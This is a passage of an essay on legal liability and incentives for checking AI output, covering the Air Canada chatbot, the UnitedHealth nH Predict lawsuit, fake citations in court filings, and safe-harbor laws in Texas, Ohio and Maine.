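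Governments could also fix the lack of data. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on the system through which pilots report safety problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report that AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, also starts with collecting incident data. It predicts that insurers could offer billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

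## Why some organizations use AI with too few checks

An insurer watches how its customers use AI only if it expects to pay claims, and most people harmed by a careless organization never make one. Because so few victims make claims, organizations without insurance also have less reason to fear paying damages. This is only one of the reasons some of them skip checks that would benefit society more than they cost.

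### Harm that nobody claims for

The best evidence on how many negligent injuries never lead to a claim comes from medicine. For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, researchers reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Localio and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, then compared the records with malpractice claims. They estimated 27,179 negligent injuries across the state and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. But most of the claims came from patients whom the reviewers didn't think negligence had harmed, so the share of negligent injuries that led to a claim was even lower than that ratio suggests, at about 1.5%.

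A chatbot's wrong answer can be harder to notice than a hospital injury. Moffatt learned that the chatbot was wrong because Air Canada refused to pay. If it had wrongly told a passenger that no discount existed, the passenger would have paid the full fare and never known. Moffatt's claim cost the airline C$812. If wronged passengers claimed as rarely as those patients, the same kind of error would cost it an average of about C$12 per wronged passenger.

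Air Canada didn't check its chatbot's answers against the fare policy on the same website. After the ruling, Ars Technica, a news site, found no chatbot on the airline's website, and Air Canada didn't explain why. If it removed the chatbot because of the case, it went from too few checks to something like a ban.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns a much larger group of people who may not have complained. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, describes it in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, until a program called nH Predict indicated that he no longer needed it. The program forecasts how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million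 others. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The complaint, filed in November 2023, alleges that patients who appealed such denials won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. At those rates, the company would reverse fewer than 2 of every 1,000 denials. The 90% success rate doesn't mean that nine in ten denials were wrong, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But private Medicare plans for older Americans show a similar pattern overall. In 2023 they denied 3.2 million requests. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

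An insurer that loses an appeal pays only for the care it should have covered anyway and the expense of handling the appeal, so it has almost no financial reason to get the first decision right.

The lawsuit could change that, but it is moving slowly. By late September 2026 it had survived a major challenge, and UnitedHealth had been forced to turn over internal information, according to Potter. No court had decided whether the denials were lawful. UnitedHealth has said that the tool only guides its staff and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they must consider each patient's circumstances and can't end coverage based only on an algorithm's forecast.

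### Companies that can't pay

The threat of a claim also deters a company less when the company couldn't pay it in full. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it treats any harm larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets (Shavell, 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*).

Suppose the harm in the example of the 1,000 customer requests is instead one possible $1 million injury, with a probability of 3% without review and 1% with review. The expected harm is the same as before, $30,000 without review and $10,000 with it. Review still costs $8,000. The table shows the deployer's expected cost in thousands of dollars.

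| Deployer's assets | No review | Review, if it pays for any harm | Review, if it pays only when it skipped review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 30 | 18 | 8 |
| $300,000 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| $100,000 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

A deployer with $1 million in assets reviews the output under either rule, and one with $100,000 reviews it under neither. One with $300,000 reviews it only under the negligence rule, because review then removes all of its liability instead of two-thirds. Shavell shows more generally that negligence keeps companies careful at lower asset levels than the other rule does, but that companies with small enough assets take too little care under negligence too.

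Such companies also overuse risky tools. The deployer with $100,000 would gain from using an unreviewed tool that saved it only $4,000 and prevented no human errors, even though the injured person's expected unpaid losses would be $27,000.

### Several people who could have checked

AI errors can go unchecked even when a second person signs off on the work. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing seven cases that didn't exist. Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT to research the brief for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, relying on Schwartz's research.

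The two lawyers didn't look up each case they cited. Their firm's research subscription covered few federal cases, but a free search would have shown that most of the invented cases didn't exist. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts that the two lawyers kept defending the cases after Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them, and that Judge Kevin Castel found they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to every judge the brief had falsely named as the author of an invented opinion. He didn't order more AI training because the firm had already arranged compulsory training.

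Organizations that share responsibility take less care when none of them bears enough of the loss. If a developer, a deployer and a consultant each expect to pay a third of any harm, a review that costs 8 and prevents 20 of harm saves each of them less than 7. None of them pays for it, even though together they would gain 12. Tort law has ways to deal with this, such as letting the injured person collect everything from one party. If that party is a deployer whose contract caps what it can recover from the developer, it may bear most of the loss, which at least gives it a reason to check.

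Courts have begun to expect opposing lawyers to catch fake citations too. The ABA Journal describes a court that declined to impose a sanction in the other side's favor, citing that side's failure to report the fakes. A Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked an opponent's citations. This adds another check, but it also lets a careless lawyer hope that the other side will catch the mistakes.

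### The reviewer who takes the blame

Many organizations respond to the risk of AI errors by having an employee approve the output. But the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

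After Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been careless, but Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that mostly drove itself and had supervised her badly.

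The lawsuit over nH Predict describes reviewers with even less room to act, too little to serve as a check on the tool's forecasts. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran the tool, set a target in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast. According to Potter, employees who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor recommended.

A company can save money by reviewing AI answers only nominally. In the 1,000-request example, review costs $8 per answer, which pays for 12 minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour. A company that allows one minute per answer spends about $670 in total instead of $8,000. It can still tell customers that a person approves every answer, and it can discipline the reviewer when one is wrong. Nominal review doesn't remove the company's vicarious liability, but it may persuade a regulator or a jury that the company took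 care, and it protects whoever designed the process.

Courts sometimes penalize an individual but not the organization. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a document containing invented quotations from real cases. When he learned that the quotations were false, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 and spared the firm because it had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Sparing the firm rewards it for training people, but gives it less reason to verify what they file.

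### Savings now, claims later

UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Lokken's care in 2022, and four years later nobody knew whether the company would owe his family anything. The savings from a shorter stay arrive at once, while any damages come years later. Despite this delay, review can still be worth its cost to the company as a whole. If damages arrive four years later and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the 20 in damages that review prevents is worth about 14 today, still more than the 8 that review costs.

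A manager may calculate differently if she gets credit this year for introducing the tool but will answer for a lawsuit only if she still has the job when it comes. She then skips the review whenever she thinks she has less than a 40% chance of still being there. Companies could correct this by withholding part of her bonus until claims have had time to appear. A compliance officer who fears blame for a lawsuit has the opposite incentive, so whether an organization is too cautious or too careless may depend on which of them has the final say.

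### Does it help to rule out "the AI did it"?

In June 2026 a court in Munich ruled that Google is liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own words and didn't give them the partial protection that search engines have for ordinary results, which mostly show what other websites have published. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the reasoning could apply to every AI answer engine if it holds. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*).

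Legislators have been ruling out the same excuse. Yao reports that a California law, AB 316, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. In Utah, according to Orrick, a company can't defend itself against a consumer protection violation by blaming generative AI. English law depends more on the facts. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UK taskforce suggests that courts look for careless decisions in designing, testing or deploying a chatbot, though a company could also be liable if it presents the chatbot as speaking for it.

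These rules probably change little for companies with good lawyers, because the defense was already weak. Air Canada tried it in a small-claims tribunal and lost. Raising a claimant's chance of winning from 90% to 100% increases expected damages by only a ninth, and the company still owes nothing to people who never claim. The Munich approach could matter more, because if a summary counts as Google's own statement, an injured business has less need to find out what went wrong inside the system.

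DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that liability influences an AI system's actions only through the organization around it, because the system has no career or savings to lose. Unless the organization responds to the threat of liability by setting controls beforehand, such as limits on what the system may change without approval, liability comes into play mainly after something has gone wrong.

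The sums an organization might have to pay for AI errors can be too small to prompt careful checks. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes payment for harm as potentially one of the strongest incentives to prevent it, but that depends on the size of the payment. Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the government, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on the automated system that penalizes people receiving unemployment benefits. In 2025 a university researcher, Christopher Rudge, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Nobody at Deloitte had checked the references properly. Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a GPT-4o model, and the government department kept the recommendations.

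Deloitte refunded only part of its fee, so it earned less from its careless work but didn't lose money on it. The embarrassment probably hurt it more than the refund, since news outlets around the world covered the story. Yet a rival still made a similar mistake. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported that a KPMG publication was full of fabrications made by AI.

### Fake citations as a test of deterrence

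Court filings should be one of the easiest places to deter careless use of AI. A reader can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, the opposing lawyer has a reason to look, and the judge can impose a fine without waiting for an injured person to sue. When news broke in 2023 that lawyers in a suit against Avianca had cited cases invented by ChatGPT, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. By May 2025 he considered that naive (Willison 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

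Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to Robert's (2026) *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Subtracting the 2026 cases leaves about 940 from all earlier years, compared with 1,273 from the first three quarters of 2026.

Penalties rose unevenly during that time. In 2026 the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, according to TrustCitation. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge removed a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

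In 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered a rule that would have made everyone certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but it decided that existing rules were a sufficient deterrent. In February 2026 Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The lawyer, Heather Hersh, had filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misstatements. Eight months earlier, a lower court had sanctioned her for reckless conduct in another case, but it did not fine her and trusted that she had learned to be diligent. The Fifth Circuit fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid.

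In 2026, however, the quarterly count started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by the time Robert wrote, putting it on course for fewer than 300. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. The counts for recent quarters may still rise as he finds more decisions. Britain doesn't show the same decline. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a tracker there went from 76 confirmed or suspected cases in early September to 100 in late October.

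These totals are all imperfect measures of deterrence. Lawyers' use of AI grew at the same time, so the share of careless users could have fallen while the number of cases rose. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. She also notes that most of the cases involve people without lawyers. Some judges are lenient with them; Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York judges avoided large fines. The more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers are a better test of deterrence in organizations.

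A falling count of fake citations may also mean that the errors are changing. Elrod observed that AI now often produces false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot than invented cases. Hicks describes briefs in which even the strongest models made concessions that the client didn't need to make, and a database of fake citations wouldn't include those errors.

### Ignorance, haste and competition

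If weak penalties were the main reason for careless filings, lawyers would have to expect to save money by not checking citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and checking them takes a lawyer 100 minutes, worth $500. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, if the errors are independent, 74% of 20-citation briefs would contain at least one invented citation. A $2,500 fine alone would then make the check worthwhile if someone notices the fakes in at least 27% of the briefs that contain them.

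The best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, invented only 1.23% of citations, which would put at least one fake citation in 22% of such briefs. With that tool, the fine makes checking worthwhile only if someone notices the fakes about nine times in ten. Better tools can therefore make a fixed fine too small. But lawyers who are caught also lose clients and reputation, and TrustCitation argues that this was Schwartz's real punishment. If a scandal costs a lawyer $50,000 of business as well as the fine, a detection rate of about 4% is enough to make checking worthwhile, even with the better tool.

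Most lawyers who knew those odds would check. Those who don't probably misjudge the risk or run out of time. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) found that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they hadn't known AI could invent information, or had thought it was a legal database. Ignorance is less plausible now, especially for the chair of an AI subcommittee. Liu and colleagues cite several recent cases in which lawyers blamed lack of time. People can also know that a tool makes mistakes and still trust a particular answer because it looks real.

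Invented references also appear in scientific papers, where judges don't impose sanctions. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimates that papers and preprints from 2025 contained at least 146,932 of them, after a sharp rise that followed the spread of AI writing tools. Scientists are rarely fined for a bad reference, so weak penalties may explain some of this. But invented references increased both where judges impose sanctions and where they don't, which suggests that the spread of the tools mattered more.

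Competition is a more plausible explanation than ignorance for the conduct alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. An insurer has its own figures on how many patients appeal and how many win, and the complaint alleges that the company understood the difference. Humana, which used the same tool, faces a similar lawsuit, and Cigna is fighting one over a different system that allegedly let its doctors reject claims in batches at about one a second. An insurer that reviewed every case carefully would have had higher costs than these rivals.

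Weak law still matters when companies compete, because competition pushes them toward the cheapest option and liability helps determine which option that is. If every insurer had to pay the full cost of its wrongful denials, including those that nobody appealed, an insurer that reviewed claims carefully would no longer be at a disadvantage.

A larger fine has no effect on people who skip checks because they don't know there is a risk. Proposed rules for lawyers would instead specify what to check. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and a Texas proposal would have anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations and quotations. Such rules would add little to lawyers' existing duties, but they would make the required check clear to the person signing. A lawyer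 with no time could still sign without doing it.

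## Rules that protect organizations able to show care

A rule that requires a specific check can also protect an organization that did the check if harm follows anyway. Legislators can make this protection weak or strong.

A clear statutory standard specifies the care an organization owes, and an organization that provides less is negligent. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the defendant took reasonable care until the injured person proves otherwise. A safe harbor protects those who meet stated conditions from liability and leaves everyone else under ordinary law. Outright immunity removes liability for the harms it covers, no matter how little care the organization took.

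### Four designs and one deployer

If the law clearly requires review, the deployer with the 1,000 customer requests gains $12,000 from reviewed use and loses $10,000 from unreviewed use. The table adds the other designs and the two kinds of unpredictable courts from the earlier example. Severe courts find fault in every case without review and in 80% of cases with it. Lenient courts find fault in 20% of cases without review and 10% with it. The presumption and the safe harbor apply only to a deployer that did the standard review, and the presumption halves its chance of losing in court.

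| Rule | Unreviewed use, severe courts | Reviewed use, severe courts | Unreviewed use, lenient courts | Reviewed use, lenient courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | −10 | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| Clear duty to review | −10 | 12 | −10 | 12 |
| Presumption of care | −10 | 8 | 14 | 11.5 |
| Safe harbor | −10 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Immunity | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |

When courts are severe and no special rule applies, the deployer does better with exhaustive review, which earns it 5.4, than with standard review. Either the safe harbor or the presumption makes standard review the best choice again. The presumption doesn't have to be strong. It only has to cut the deployer's chance of losing from 80% to below 60%.

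Neither rule changes anything under lenient courts. A deployer that expects to pay only 1 in damages after a review won't spend 8 on the review to avoid that 1. The clear duty works there because it also raises the cost of skipping the review from 6 to 30. Safe harbors therefore help prevent bans and excessive checking but do much less to prevent carelessness.

Immunity leads the deployer to skip the review. Unreviewed use still produces a total gain of 40, compared with zero under a ban, so immunity looks better to people who think bans are the bigger problem.

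### Texas and the search for violations

According to Lyons, employers in New York City can't use AI to help with hiring decisions unless they arrange a bias audit every year. This is close to a clear standard for one kind of tool, but it doesn't protect employers, who can still lose a discrimination suit after paying for the audit.

Texas offers more protection. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* covers both developers and deployers and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Only the attorney general can enforce its rules on AI use in court, and he must first give an organization 60 days to fix the problem. If the organization fixes it, documents the fix and changes its policies, he can't sue. Otherwise a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it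 considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each it doesn't.

The act also contains a defense that rewards organizations for looking for violations. An organization escapes liability for a violation that it discovers by testing its system or that someone else reports to it, even if it follows no risk management framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, but following it is not a defense in itself. An organization that substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI, or with another recognized framework, escapes liability only for a violation that it discovers through its own internal review, in addition to those found by testing or reported by others.

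The act gives deployers little to fear. Its main prohibitions on private companies apply only to intentional conduct, such as deploying a system in order to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. A store doesn't violate the act when its chatbot gives careless advice about a wall bracket. The injured shopper can't sue under the act but could probably still bring an ordinary negligence claim. The act's presumption of reasonable care wouldn't help the store against that claim, because the presumption covers only care "as required under this chapter".

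### Ohio's bargain over data security

The closest existing model for an AI safe harbor protects companies after data breaches. In 2012 hackers took millions of records from the insurer Nationwide, and regulators and state attorneys general investigated for five years. Nobody in the settlement talks could say what "reasonable security" meant. Curtiss (2026), in *Carrot Beats Stick*, recounts that Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, then asked a group of experts which practices companies should follow and how the state could get them to. The experts proposed an economic reward instead of a threat.

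Under the 2018 law that resulted, a company that creates, maintains and follows a written security program gets a defense against negligence claims over a data breach. The program has to reasonably conform to a recognized framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework, and suit the company's size, resources and data. The company has to prove that it meets these conditions, so the law makes a lawsuit easier for the company to win but doesn't prevent anyone from filing one. It gives no protection against the attorney general.

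A working group of state attorneys general argued for such laws in CWAG (2021), observing that almost all businesses want to protect their customers' data but often wonder, "Am I doing enough?" Organizations that deploy AI face the same uncertainty when they can't tell how much review a court will expect.

Other states have passed variations of Ohio's law. Utah's also covers claims that a company responded badly to a breach or failed to notify people, but it doesn't protect a company that knew of the threat and didn't act in reasonable time. Connecticut's law protects companies only from punitive damages, the extra sums that courts add to punish a defendant. Oklahoma's law applies to hospitals. In 2025 Texas passed one for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

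Iowa tried to define reasonable care numerically. A program is large enough if it costs at least as much as the "maximum probable loss", which the state defines as the possible damage multiplied by its probability. This is Learned Hand's P times L, but Iowa compares the cost of the whole program with the harm still expected, not with the harm the program prevents. For the 1,000 customer requests, the standard review would fail Iowa's test because it costs 8 and leaves 10 of expected harm. The exhaustive review would pass because it costs 14 and leaves 6, although the standard review is better overall, with cost and remaining harm totaling 18 rather than 20. Curtiss worries about the opposite problem, that a company could choose its loss data to justify spending less.

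Nobody has measured whether Ohio's law made data safer. By January 2026 no court had tested it, and Curtiss writes that the effect of these laws is "yet to be seen". State senator Bob Hackett, a sponsor of the Ohio law, thinks it is probably discouraging some lawsuits. He may be right, but the lack of court rulings could also mean that the law has had no effect.

Breach notification laws provide some related evidence. Many states excuse companies from telling customers about a breach if the lost data was encrypted, which rewards companies for adopting one named precaution. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found that hospitals with encryption software did not report fewer data losses, and reported more losses from fraud and missing equipment. Hospitals with more to lose may have been more likely to buy the software, so the finding doesn't prove that encryption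 made staff careless. But it suggests that a company can adopt a recommended measure and be no safer.

When a rule shields organizations from lawsuits, bad publicity may not replace the threat of being sued. *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) cites research by Makridis that linked the average-sized breach to an improvement in the company's brand, perhaps because more people had heard of the company. But trust fell for companies that deal mainly with consumers.

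### Maine's guidelines for doctors

In 1990, long before Ohio protected companies this way, Maine passed a law to test whether protecting doctors from lawsuits would reduce defensive medicine. Doctors who joined the program could defend themselves against a malpractice claim by showing that they had followed guidelines written by their own profession. Only the doctor could use the guidelines this way in a case, so the law provided a safe harbor without creating a new duty.

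*Maine shields physicians from malpractice charges* reports that 93% of the state's emergency physicians, 96% of its obstetricians, 90% of its anesthesiologists and more than 97% of eligible radiologists enrolled in the project. Smith (2011), in *Maine’s Medical Liability Demonstration Project*, reports that more than 400 doctors enrolled in total and that 19 guidelines were issued between 1990 and 1992.

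In 1995 federal auditors tried to find out whether the guidelines had reduced defensive medicine, but they couldn't. GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) explains that the state's main malpractice insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems and that doctors recorded diagnoses and procedures inconsistently. Smith reports that the state extended the project to eight years, then let it lapse after the project's supporters concluded that no doctor had used the defense in a court case.

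Maine's doctors wanted the protection, but nobody could show that it changed how they practiced. A defense that works only after someone has sued probably does little to reassure doctors who fear being sued at all, as the accused doctors in Florida seemed to.

In *Reducing the Cost of Defensive Medicine*, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, later proposed a version that would legally protect doctors who document that they followed evidence-based guidelines, using qualified record systems and decision-support software that incorporates those guidelines. Unlike the rules in the dosage model, this plan would make using the software part of the legally safe course, but only when its advice agrees with the guidelines.

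### Testing without creating evidence

An organization that audits its AI system creates a record of every fault the audit finds, and an injured person's lawyer may later ask for that record. The farm that preferred not to buy the camera had a similar reason to stay ignorant.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination against people applying for loans, has since 1996 included a limited privilege for lenders that test their own compliance. A lender might, for instance, send pairs of testers who differ only in race to ask about the same loan. If it finds a likely violation and takes appropriate corrective action, neither regulators nor applicants can obtain the results for use in a case under the act.

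The privilege covers only tests that produce new information, so it doesn't protect a statistical analysis of existing loan files, and the files themselves stay available. An audit of an AI system could be protected if it gives the system invented applicants who differ in one trait, which is much like sending out paired testers, but not if it compares the system's past decisions by race, which is an analysis of existing files. A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results.

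Suppose an employer has used a hiring tool for a year and plans to use it for another. There is a one-in-five chance that the tool unfairly rejects some group, which would cost the applicants 100 a year. Rejected applicants can seldom prove this, so the employer expects to pay for only 10% of that harm. An audit costs 1, and a repair, if needed, costs 2. If applicants could obtain the audit report, they would recover half of the first year's harm.

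Without an audit, the employer expects to pay 4 over the two years. With an audit whose report applicants can obtain, it expects to pay 11.4, so it doesn't audit. With a privileged audit, it expects to pay 3.4, so it audits and repairs the tool if necessary, which prevents 20 of expected harm in the second year. Applicants lose nothing from the privilege here, because without it the report wouldn't exist.

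Protecting an employer that audits for bias would leave the people affected by that bias worse off if the employer would have audited anyway, to protect its reputation or satisfy an insurer. The requirement to correct the problem limits the harm, since an employer that finds bias and leaves it in place gets no protection.

The Texas defense for violations found by testing goes further in one way, because it removes the penalty instead of only keeping the test results out of the case. But it applies only to the attorney general's action under the Texas act, so an applicant suing under another law could still ask for the test results.

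### Shields for developers

Most recent proposals would protect developers, which would leave the deployer as the main party an injured person could sue.

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would make AI developers immune from civil liability for their products' errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use those products to serve clients. A developer would have to publish a description of the system's training data, performance and limits, along with the instructions that shape its behavior, and update both within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a serious new flaw. A developer that acted recklessly would get no protection. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

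Senator Cynthia Lummis, the bill's sponsor, denied in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that it creates "blanket immunity" and said that professionals would still have a duty to verify a system's output. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, making only the deployer liable works best if customers can see how accurate a system is. The bill's disclosure rules are a step toward that. But the bill would give a doctor who already avoids AI for fear of a lawsuit another reason to avoid it, because a patient could no longer recover part of the damages from the developer.

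Illinois considered limiting liability for much larger disasters. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a developer of the most expensive models would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes $1 billion in property damage. It must result from weapons of mass destruction or from the AI doing something, without meaningful human involvement, that would be a crime if a person did it. In return, the developer would publish a report on its tests and a safety protocol, which it would write itself and have to follow only before releasing the model.

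OpenAI supported the bill (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026), while critics thought it unusually permissive. It stalled in May 2026, when the senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). On 6 July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit requirement starts in 2028, and only the state can enforce the act (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

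Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies judge developers. A government commission would license several of these bodies. Developers could volunteer for certification, with an audit every year, and certified developers would not have to pay for harm that other people cause by misusing their systems. This protection would not cover recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, or harm from the developer's own use of its systems.

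Ball argues that nobody can sue the phone company when a criminal uses a phone for fraud, and that AI will be a similarly basic technology. A general-purpose AI system can help with almost anything, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. He also thinks juries are a bad source of technical standards. The phone comparison is weaker where the developer can see and refuse a harmful request, which a phone company mostly can't. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards developers should have.

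Under his proposal, a company that misused a certified system would be solely liable to its victims. A company choosing a supplier could use the certificate as evidence that it had chosen carefully.

### Small aircraft after 1994

The best evidence on what happens when lawmakers shield a manufacturer from liability comes from small aircraft. Ball lists airplane makers among the businesses that struggled to afford or even get liability insurance in the 1980s. American shipments of general aviation aircraft, which exclude airline and military planes, fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986.

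The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. People injured on the ground could still sue, as could people hurt by a defect the manufacturer had concealed from safety regulators. Cessna resumed making small aircraft in 1996, and the industry's shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000. The economy was also growing quickly, so the law doesn't explain the whole increase.

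The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that ending manufacturers' liability for older aircraft reduced the probability of an accident by about 14%. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night, and took more precautions, such as wearing seat belts and filing flight plans. Apparently some had been less careful when they or their families could expect money from the manufacturer.

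This supports the argument that shielding a developer makes its customers more careful, but the comparison with AI has two weaknesses. First, a careless pilot may die in the crash, while a careless deployer mostly hurts other people, so it becomes more careful only if it expects to pay them. Second, the law covered planes that the manufacturer had designed at least 18 years earlier and could do little to improve. An AI developer can improve its product next month, and a shield would weaken its reason to do so.

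### Paper programs and old standards

Critics of safe harbors worry that organizations will complete the paperwork without taking care. Suppose the safe harbor requires only a written AI policy, which costs the deployer 1. Unreviewed use is then worth 19 to the deployer and reviewed use 11, so the deployer writes the policy and reviews nothing, which is almost the same result as with immunity.

Legislators can limit the protection to deployers that show someone reviewed the answer that caused the harm. Curtiss similarly wants hospitals to prove actual compliance, arguing that a security program nobody follows does not help patients. Utah denies protection to companies that ignored a known threat. These conditions make the safe harbor harder to abuse, but they also give the two sides more to dispute in court, and avoiding such disputes is the main reason a cautious company wants protection.

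A standard can also become outdated. If a safe harbor had protected every tug owner who followed the trade's written standards, and those standards hadn't mentioned radios, the barge owners in *T.J. Hooper* would have lost their case. AI standards could fall behind in the same way. NIST published its guidance on generative AI in July 2024, and the Texas act refers to the most recent version, which helps only if NIST keeps it up to date.

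Ohio gives companies a year to meet a revised framework, and Connecticut gives them six months. Curtiss thinks small organizations may find it impossible to comply in six months and give up on the protection. Legislators can also put an expiry date on the safe harbor, as Maine did, so that it lapses unless they decide it still works. But a company that expects the protection to end soon has less reason to build the review system needed to qualify for it.

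A presumption of care works better than a safe harbor when standards are outdated, because plaintiffs can rebut it. The barge owners could have done so by showing that radios were cheap and that weather broadcasts had warned of the storm. Ball suggests that legislators protect certified developers completely from liability for smaller harms, for example below $500 million in property damage, and give them only a presumption above that. He concedes that some developers might not volunteer for weaker protection. Lyons complained that Colorado's original act imposed onerous requirements and gave companies only a presumption in return.

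Shackelford and colleagues propose a common minimum for all organizations, with separate guidance for each sector. Deployers of AI could use a similar approach, since a hospital and a hardware chain need very different kinds of review.

### Who writes the standard and who goes unpaid

A safe harbor gives power to whoever writes its conditions. Maine's doctors followed guidelines from their own profession, and OpenAI backed a bill under which developers would have written their own protocols. Under Ball's plan, several private bodies would compete for developers' business, which could reward the most lenient. He therefore wants the commission to be able to revoke a negligent body's license, ending the protection of every developer it had certified, so that developers have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. He calls this a "blunt instrument", and a commission might hesitate to use it against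 a body that had certified most of the industry. He also suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many can come from the industry.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* argues that Ohio's law lets companies avoid compensating victims of data breaches and encourages a race to the bottom. Defenders can reply that negligence law already denies compensation to victims when the company was careful, so a well-designed safe harbor denies it only to those who would have won because a court mistakenly found a careful company negligent.

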